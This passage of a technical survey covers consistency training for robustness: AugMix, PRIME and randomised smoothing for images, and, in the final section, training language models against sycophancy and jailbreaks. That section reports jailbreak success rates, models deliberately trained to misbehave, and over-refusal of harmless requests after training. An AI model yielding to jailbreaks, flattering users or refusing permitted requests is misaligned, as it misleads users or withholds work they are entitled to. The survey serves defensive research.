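2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
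4. Mix this average with the original, in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in the three altered images. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of the altered values is 0.44, and mixing that equally with the original value gives 0.47. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but mixing keeps the result closer to the original.

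AugMix makes two such copies and compares the predictions for the original and both copies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the mean is (0.77, 0.23) and the divergence is 0.044. AugMix multiplies this by 12, which adds 0.53 to the loss. Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, which is log 3 (about 1.10) for three predictions. One altered copy worked less well than two, and a third added little.

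To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and one that blanks out part of the image. They also left out noise and blur. But the separation is incomplete. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) later showed in *PRIME* that mixing an image with shifted and slanted copies of itself produces an effect very like blur, and that mixing it with a copy whose bright pixels are inverted resembles one of the noise corruptions.

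### Separating the loss from the images

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR test images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the error of a wide residual network on both datasets as they added the components of AugMix.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
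| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, random operations reduced error by 9.9 points, mixing reduced it by another 3.9, and adding the consistency loss reduced it by 1.9 more. Without mixing, the loss reduced error by 2.3 points. The loss helped more on CIFAR-100-C, where adding it after mixing reduced error by 3.9 points, about as much as mixing did. Some of the loss's benefit may come from extra computation, because it requires the network to process three versions of each image.

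On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error, which measures errors relative to AlexNet's, from 80.6% to 68.4%. Modas and colleagues list 76.7% without AugMix and 65.3% with it for published versions of the networks, so both comparisons show an improvement of 11 to 12 points. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell most for contrast (from 79% to 58%) and motion blur (from 84% to 66%), and least for brightness (from 65% to 58%).

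Predictions also became steadier on the short image sequences of ImageNet-P, where the flip rate fell from 57.2% to 37.4%. Four of the ten perturbations shift, rotate, tilt or scale the image, and AugMix had already trained the network on shifts and rotations. But the flip rate fell at least as clearly for snow, from 66% to 38%, and for motion blur, from 62% to 30%.

### Better transformations without the loss

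PRIME, by Modas and colleagues, keeps AugMix's random chains and mixing but replaces the list of operations with three families of random transformations: small filters, smooth warps and colour remappings. The transformations are as random as possible for a chosen strength and smoothness.

The PRIME experiments used a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ten corruptions chosen to look different from the usual 15.

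| Training | Clean accuracy | Usual corruptions | Unlike corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0% | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| AugMix | 88.7% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| PRIME without the loss | 87.1% | 68.8% | – |
| PRIME with the loss | 85.9% | 71.6% | 65.0% |

The choice of transformations mattered more than the Jensen–Shannon loss. The transformations raised accuracy on the usual corruptions by 19.1 points, while the loss added 2.8 points and came with a drop of 1.2 points on clean images. These differences are approximate because the two PRIME rows come from different experiments in the paper. A similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C gives 89.3% without the loss and 89.8% with it. On the full ImageNet, Modas and colleagues left the loss out to save computation, and PRIME still reached 55.0% on corrupted images, compared with 48.3% for AugMix with its loss.

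Colour changes raised accuracy on noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%, although PRIME adds no noise in training. Filters were the most useful single family, with 64.1% overall accuracy, compared with 53.8% for warps alone.

PRIME's advantage depends partly on how closely its augmented images resemble the corrupted test images. Modas and colleagues used each method to generate 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images, then used a separate network's features to find the version most similar to each test corruption. On average, PRIME's closest versions were more than twice as close as AugMix's. PRIME's gain over standard training fell from 21.9 points on the usual benchmark to 9.9 on the ten dissimilar corruptions, and AugMix's fell from 11.0 to 5.9. Both methods give some general robustness, but the usual benchmark probably overstates it.

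### Vision transformers

How much the loss helps may also depend on the architecture. In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size on ImageNet, with several kinds of augmentation. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Adding the Jensen–Shannon loss raised the transformer's clean accuracy with every augmentation, and often raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C by close to five points. For the ResNet-50, the loss helped with some augmentations and hurt with others.

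The transformer's best results came from StyleAug, which gives an image the colours and textures of another image in the batch while mostly preserving its shapes. With StyleAug and the loss, the transformer was more accurate on corrupted images than any of the ResNet-50s, although its clean accuracy was lower. Even plain random crops worked better with the loss.

Umakantha and colleagues suggest that transformers need more help of this kind because their design assumes less about images than a convolution does. However, the comparison changed more than the loss. The network trained without the consistency loss learned labels from altered images, while the one trained with it learned labels from the originals and used the altered copies only for matching. The runs with the loss also processed about three times as many images per example and used smaller batches. The results show that the whole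 procedure suited the transformer, but not how much of the benefit came from matching predictions.

### Does training against attacks help with corruptions?

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to corruptions, but it also makes it less accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged results over four architectures:

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-P flip probability |
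|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Corruption added 23.6 points of error after standard training but only 9.9 after adversarial training. Most of that benefit is lost in the total error on corrupted images, because the adversarially trained networks already misclassified 17.3% of clean images. AugMix had both a low clean error and a small increase under corruption.

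On larger images, adversarial training can reduce accuracy under common corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training against l-infinity attacks can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and contrast, and that the same tendency appears on corrupted MNIST digits. It notes that two earlier studies found the opposite, one for adversarial logit pairing on small ImageNet pictures and one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C.

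The perturbation budget may explain some of this disagreement, since a budget chosen to resist attacks may not suit fog or blur. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images when the budget suits them, and that adding AugMix improves it further. It also finds that training with Gaussian noise tends to overfit to the one noise strength used, much as Laermann and colleagues had observed.

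### Does training on noise help against attacks?

The tests that accompanied TRADES showed that training on random noise gives almost no protection against a strong attack. Laermann and colleagues found that stability training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy under the one-step attack, but they warned that this was little evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on attacks and random noise. For images that a network classified correctly without noise, they measured how often its prediction stayed correct under random noise. Adversarial training beat training on noise by this measure, and they concluded that adversarial training generally makes networks robust to random noise without training specifically for it.

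Scoring a network only on the images it classifies correctly without noise favours networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy corrects for this, and gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows this share for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to the stated size added to each pixel value.

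| Training | Clean | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.8% | 49.0% |

After this correction, training on noise is clearly better at 0.03 and 0.08. At 0.12, Gaussian training and adversarial training perform equally well. Adversarial training therefore gives stability under noise but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, so it is worth using mainly when the noise is strong or an attacker is present. TRADES did slightly worse than PGD training under noise but slightly better under AutoAttack.

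*PRBench* also includes a method that samples many noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The method kept 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. The comparison does not include stability training or AugMix, so it doesn't show whether matching predictions under noise would work better than training on the noisy images directly.

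### What large-scale pretraining has changed

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar images when they were trained only on clean photographs. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of web images, some of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found images resembling ImageNet-C's corrupted ones in LAION, a widely used collection of web images. They argue that high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones.

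To test this, they designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with image patches, like stickers. Using 16 broad classes, they tested a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 99.8% on undistorted images but averaged 57% over the six distortions, ranging from 25% with stickers to 88% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Fine-tuning on the same distortions raised the average to 88%, so most of the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified correctly.

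Pretraining on the web appears to have improved robustness to new distortions as well as familiar ones. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, although the models had probably never seen these distortions in training.

Ordinary image edits still cause some errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on CLIP and on DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without captions or labels. On ImageNet, the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 68.4% on clean images to 59.0% under glass blur and 65.1% under JPEG compression. The DINOv2 classifier's accuracy fell less, from 86.6% to 82.2% in its worst case, defocus blur. Larger encoders were more stable in the DINOv2 family but generally less stable in the CLIP family.

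Fine-tuning a pretrained network on one corruption does not protect it from others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision transformer on blur barely changed its accuracy on noisy images, and fine-tuning on noise barely changed its accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed. This was ordinary training with labels, not a consistency loss, but it suggests that pretrained networks still need training on varied alterations.

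Fine-tuning for a new task can also reduce the robustness a model gained in pretraining. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes several methods that counter this in CLIP by keeping the fine-tuned model's features or scores close to those of the original. These methods enforce consistency between two models on the same image, whereas stability training and AugMix enforce it within one model across different versions of an image.

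Liu and colleagues combined both kinds. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 20,000 unlabelled photographs to maximise

cos(new(x), new(x′)) + λ × cos(new(x), original(x)),

where new and original are the features from the two encoders, x′ is a compressed copy of the image, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features. The first term makes the features of clean and compressed images agree, and the second keeps them useful. With λ = 0, the encoder became steadier but less accurate on clean images. With λ = 1, it also became steadier, and its clean accuracy hardly changed.

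Their main results do not include accuracy on compressed images after fine-tuning. In the original encoders, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the features of altered copies spread farther apart, so reducing the spread should reduce errors. But that pattern may not hold after training that targets the spread directly, because an encoder can bring features closer together without making the classes easier to tell apart.

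## How does consistency under noise enlarge guaranteed radii?

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and the certified radius grows as more copies agree. On CIFAR-10, adding a consistency loss to training on noisy images raised certified robust accuracy (CRA) at an l2 radius of 1 from 22.0% to 37.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.0%. On ImageNet, a noise-based method has reached a CRA of 54.3% at that radius, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. But each of its certificates takes thousands of model evaluations and has a small chance of being wrong.

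### From votes to a radius

The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the base classifier's label, and repeats this many times. The most common label is the prediction. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no l2 change shorter than

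R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case, the base classifier whose share of correct votes falls fastest as the image moves. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is 1.28σ from the boundary, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. Moving the image that far towards the boundary ties the vote. Any other base classifier with the same vote shares is at least as stable, so the radius is valid for all of them. The vote shares alone can't justify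 a larger radius, because the base classifier might actually have a flat boundary.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 194. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy copies. On ImageNet, this gave a CRA of 37% at radius 1 and an accuracy of 57% without an attack.

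### The Lipschitz constant of a vote

Averaging over noise also limits the Lipschitz constant. When the image moves a short distance, most of the noisy copies the classifier might see stay the same, so the vote shares can change only gradually, even if the base classifier's own output jumps. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that for σ = 1, the transformed share Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For other noise levels, the constant is at most 1/σ.

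The radius formula follows from the limit on how fast the transformed shares can change. With σ = 0.5, each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The top class's value can fall at that rate while the runner-up's rises equally fast, so the gap between them closes by at most 4 per unit. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap between the transformed values is 2.56, so the guaranteed radius is 2.56 / 4 = 0.64.

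The same paper bounds the Lipschitz constant of the untransformed share at about 0.8/σ, which would give a radius of only 0.25 in this example. The transformation helps because a vote share near 0 or 1 changes more slowly than one near 0.5.

Smoothing thus provides a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the network's layers. Raising σ lowers the constant but also hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes.

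### Estimating the vote

No one can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They replaced p_A with a lower confidence limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and p_B with 1 minus that limit. The radius then simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is now the lower limit.

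The number of samples limits the radius even when every noisy copy gets the same label. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, compared with a radius of only 2.46σ after 1,000.

The simplified formula also gives no certificate when the winning class has less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still give one. For example, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.45 and 0.20 for the top two classes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

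### A loss that makes noisy copies agree

If a network gave the same prediction on every noisy copy, the winning share would be 1 and only the number of samples would limit the radius. Small gains in agreement enlarge the radius most when the vote is already lopsided. Raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore trained the network to agree with itself under noise. For each image, the training step makes m noisy copies, computes a prediction pᵢ for each and averages them into a mean prediction p̄. The loss is

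average over copies of [ loss(x + δᵢ) + λ × KL(p̄, pᵢ) ] + λ × H(p̄),

where δᵢ is the noise in copy i, λ sets the weight of the added terms, and H is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose the predictions on two copies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their mean is (0.7, 0.3), the KL divergences average 0.12 and the entropy is 0.61, so the two terms total 0.73. If both copies gave (0.7, 0.3), the divergence would be zero but the entropy would still be 0.61. If both gave (0.99, 0.01), the total would be only 0.06.

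The entropy term prevents predictions from becoming nearly uniform, which Jeong and Shin found often happened when they used the KL term alone with a large weight. Such predictions are consistent but useless. The method needs at least two noisy copies of each input, because the prediction for a single copy always equals the mean. On MNIST, two copies worked almost as well as four or eight.

Stability training uses a similar loss but compares the predictions on noisy copies with the prediction on the clean image. Jeong and Shin's loss leaves out the clean image because the smoothed classifier's vote counts only predictions on noisy copies.

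### What the loss gained, and at what cost

Jeong and Shin compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, and MACER maximises an approximation of the certified radius.

| Training | Clean | CRA at 0.5 | CRA at 1 | CRA at 1.5 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | – |
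| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | – |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 |

With λ = 10, the consistency loss added 14 points of CRA at radius 1 and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Doubling λ added only another 1.4 points at that radius and lowered clean accuracy by almost six points. Training took about twice as long as with noise alone, because of the second copy, but much less time than with MACER or SmoothAdv.

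The loss added little to a network that already had stronger training. Combined with the tuned SmoothAdv, it raised CRA at radius 1 only from 37.2% to 37.5%.

On ImageNet, again with σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin reported that CRA at radius 1 rose from 37% to 41%, while clean accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. For the consistency loss, Sun, Mao and colleagues list a CRA of 44.0% at the same radius and a clean accuracy of 55.0% in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

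Sun and colleagues object mainly to the average certified radius, which many papers use to rank methods. It counts each misclassified image as having a radius of zero. Suppose half of the images show cats, half show lorries, and σ is 1. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a radius of 3.81 on every cat, so its average is 1.9. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image averages only 1.28.

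They found that the methods with a high average, including the consistency loss, improved on easy images and got worse on hard ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the consistency loss lowered clean accuracy from 81.3% to 75.8% and barely raised CRA at radius 0.25, from 66.7% to 67.4%. Its advantage appeared only at larger radii.

Their experiments also help separate the effect of the consistency loss from that of the extra noisy copies it uses. With σ = 0.5, training on four noisy copies per image without the loss gave a CRA of 23.7% at radius 1, whereas the consistency loss gave 35.9%, so the extra copies explain little of the gain. Dropping the hardest training images gave 29.0%. The loss therefore does enlarge the radii, but dropping difficult images achieves some of the same effect.

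### Denoising before the vote

Denoised smoothing, a later method, can use classifiers trained without noise. It puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the certificate still holds.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model generates images by removing noise step by step, and is trained on many noise levels. They chose the noise level that matched σ, used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and passed that estimate to an ordinary classifier. Using the full sequence of steps made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds new noise and destroys information about the original image.

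Without any further training, the method reached a CRA of 54.3% on ImageNet at radius 1 and 77.1% on clean images. It did less well at large radii. At radius 3, its CRA was 13.1%, while the best earlier method had 23.4%.

Much of this success depends on the classifier, which had 305 million parameters and was trained on extra data. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with a classifier of about 90 million parameters and reported a CRA of 41.4% at radius 1. For a related method that adds a second round of smoothing after the denoiser, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5, but Lei and colleagues measured at most 28.2% in their own set-up.

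Lei and colleagues returned to a single network and used consistency in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the network learned to give similar features to the same image at neighbouring noise levels and different features to different images. They then fine-tuned it with a close variant of Jeong and Shin's loss, which directly compares the predictions on two noisy copies. A 90-million-parameter network reached 45.2% at radius 1 and took 6 seconds to certify an image, compared with almost four minutes for their version of the diffusion method. A 177-million-parameter network reached 51.2%.

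It is unclear how much the consistency term contributed to these results, because Lei and colleagues did not report how the same network performed when fine-tuned without it. They found that a vision transformer was hard to train from scratch with this loss, but trained smoothly after the pretraining.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) tested a related term separately. They trained on a mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise and used KL divergences to match predictions under the mixture to those under each kind of noise. On CIFAR-10, the term raised the average certified radius from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy from 61.8% to 59.3%. They also found that a network trained with Jeong and Shin's loss at σ = 0.25 had a larger average radius when certified at σ = 0.30.

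Matching predictions under noise therefore still improves on plain training on noisy inputs. There is less evidence that it helps when a network already has stronger training or a good denoiser.

### Probabilistic and deterministic certificates

At an l2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, noise-based certificates cover far more images than LipNeXt's deterministic ones:

| Method | Clean | CRA at 1 | Model evaluations per image |
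|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing, noise training | 57% | 37% | about 100,000 |
| Smoothing, consistency loss | 55.0% | 44.0% | about 100,000 |
| Smoothing, consistency pretraining and fine-tuning | 68.2% | 51.2% | about 100,000 |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | 77.1% | 54.3% | about 10,000, each with two networks |

The smoothing figures come from samples of 500 or 1,000 test images, so their sampling errors are about two points, which is too small to explain the gap to LipNeXt.

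Certifying a prediction takes much more computation than making one. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card, but only 0.15 seconds to make a prediction without a certificate, because 100 noisy copies were enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) may make certification faster. It replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a local linear approximation of the network, and reports higher CRA than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

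A noise-based certificate can also be wrong. With the usual settings, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large, which allows up to about 1,000 false certificates in a million. The same 100,000 samples can reduce this risk a thousandfold if the certified radius is made modestly smaller. After a unanimous vote, the radius would shrink only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. This weakens the argument by Hu and colleagues that the risk rules out smoothing where security is critical and that reducing it would take many more samples. LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, although rounding could still invalidate some of them.

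Smoothing has another weakness at prediction time, because the certificate covers the vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system samples a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force the system to abstain. Even without an attack, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

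## Can consistency training steady language models when prompts change?

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt or adds an irrelevant remark. Consistency training reduces this by teaching the model to answer the altered prompt as it would the original. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests. The model learns to copy its own answers, whether good or bad. In models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, consistency training usually increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Few certificates like those for images exist for text.

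### What counts as a small change in text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so a "small" change to text usually means one that shouldn't change the correct answer, such as a paraphrase, a new layout for the answer options, or an irrelevant cue like the user's own guess.

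The number of changed characters is a poor guide to whether a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "the treatment is now safe" into "the treatment is not safe", while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers. For each token, their attention layers compute a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the dot products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this standard form, dot-product attention, has no global Lipschitz constant.

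The reason is visible with a single number per token. For the first token, attention returns

the sum over j of P_j × x_j, where P_j is proportional to exp(x₁ × x_j).

When x₁ is zero, every dot product is zero, so all tokens get the same weight and the output is their mean. As x₁ moves away from zero, the weights shift towards tokens at one end of the range. The slope at x₁ = 0 is the variance of the inputs plus 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. For the inputs (0, s, −s), the slope is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. With s = 10, moving the first input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.67. Because s can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

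Bounding the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite. A finite vocabulary bounds the embeddings that enter the first layer, but the resulting constant can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

Kim and colleagues also designed L2 attention, which bases the weights on the distance between tokens instead of their dot product. In a simple version of the example with s = 10, the two distant tokens would each get a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ and have almost no effect on the output. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs if both tokens pass through the same weight matrix before they are compared. The proved l2 bound on this constant still grows with the length of the text, by a factor of about five between 100 and 1,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues used L2 attention to build invertible networks, not to certify predictions.

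### Certificates and penalties for text

A small Lipschitz constant in embedding space would guarantee little when spelling or wording changes, because replacing one token can move its embedding a long way. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured distance in character edits instead in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If each edit can reduce a classifier's margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.5 guarantees that two edits cannot change the prediction.

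LipsLev computes a Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance for convolutional text classifiers and trains them to keep it at 1. One forward pass then gives the certificate, about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. On AG-News, a set of news articles divided equally among four topics, the verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. A classifier that always named the same topic would score 25% at any distance, so the two-edit guarantee is too weak to be useful. A paraphrase also usually takes far more than two edits.

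An older approach, *SMART* (2019), fine-tuned language models with a smoothness penalty, without providing a certificate. It penalised how much the output changes when the embeddings move within a small range, much as virtual adversarial training does for images. The penalty in effect measures the local Lipschitz constant, and was mainly meant to prevent overfitting when a task has little training data. Most of the shifted embeddings don't correspond to actual words, so stability in this space may not carry over to paraphrases.

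### Copying the model's own clean answer

Newer methods work with whole prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an added cue. For sycophancy, the cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse), the cue was the text around the harmful request.

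Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to the model's output:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its answer.
2. Add the cue to the prompt.
3. Train the model to produce the recorded answer to the prompt with the cue.

Suppose a model answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" but "5" when the user adds that they like the number 5. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains it to answer "4" in both cases. The training target is the model's own answer to the original question, so nobody has to write the correct answer, but the model's answer has to be good.

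Activation consistency training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues' own method, compares activations, the numbers that the network computes internally after each layer. It minimises the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖activations(prompt with cue) − original activations(clean prompt)‖².

The original activations come from a fixed copy of the model. Matching every token made training unstable, so ACT matches only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

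A test without training suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the same prompts without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of reasoning and science questions, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered the unaltered questions.

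| Model | Avoided suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

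The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini, which was already less sycophantic, gained three points from BCT and less than one from ACT, and lost a little accuracy. Training on the model's own answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

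### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the training examples where the model refused the clean request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 per model. They tested on two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded: ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered: XSTest | WildJailbreak |
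|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped most attacks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. These requests are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary users would be lower. The two sets of harmless requests are also small (86 and 105 requests). Some other BCT settings led to fewer refusals but stopped fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but they did not test this.

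Answers from the previous Gemini model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave less protection than BCT but caused fewer refusals. Fresh answers were clearly better for sycophancy but not clearly better for jailbreaks, perhaps because Gemini 2.0 Flash was much closer in ability to the model being trained than GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

ACT stopped far fewer attacks than BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 56.3%, while BCT reduced it to 11.0%. However, ACT caused no extra refusals on either harmless set. The two methods seem to change the model in different ways, since BCT moved the activations for clean and altered prompts further apart even though it made the answers agree. Combining them on Gemini worked about as well as BCT alone.

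### Majority votes across prompt formats

BCT needs to know which prompt is the clean one. When several wordings are equally good, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let them vote. Their method works on classification tasks and needs no correct labels:

1. Put the same question into every available format, and record the model's answer to each.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, treat the majority answer as correct and train the model to give it in every format. Otherwise, skip the question.
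3. Average the predictions of the formats that chose the majority answer most confidently, and use a KL divergence to pull the other formats towards that average.

Agreement here is the chance that two different formats, chosen at random, lead to the same answer. If seven of ten formats give one answer and three give another, agreement is 48/90, or about 53%.

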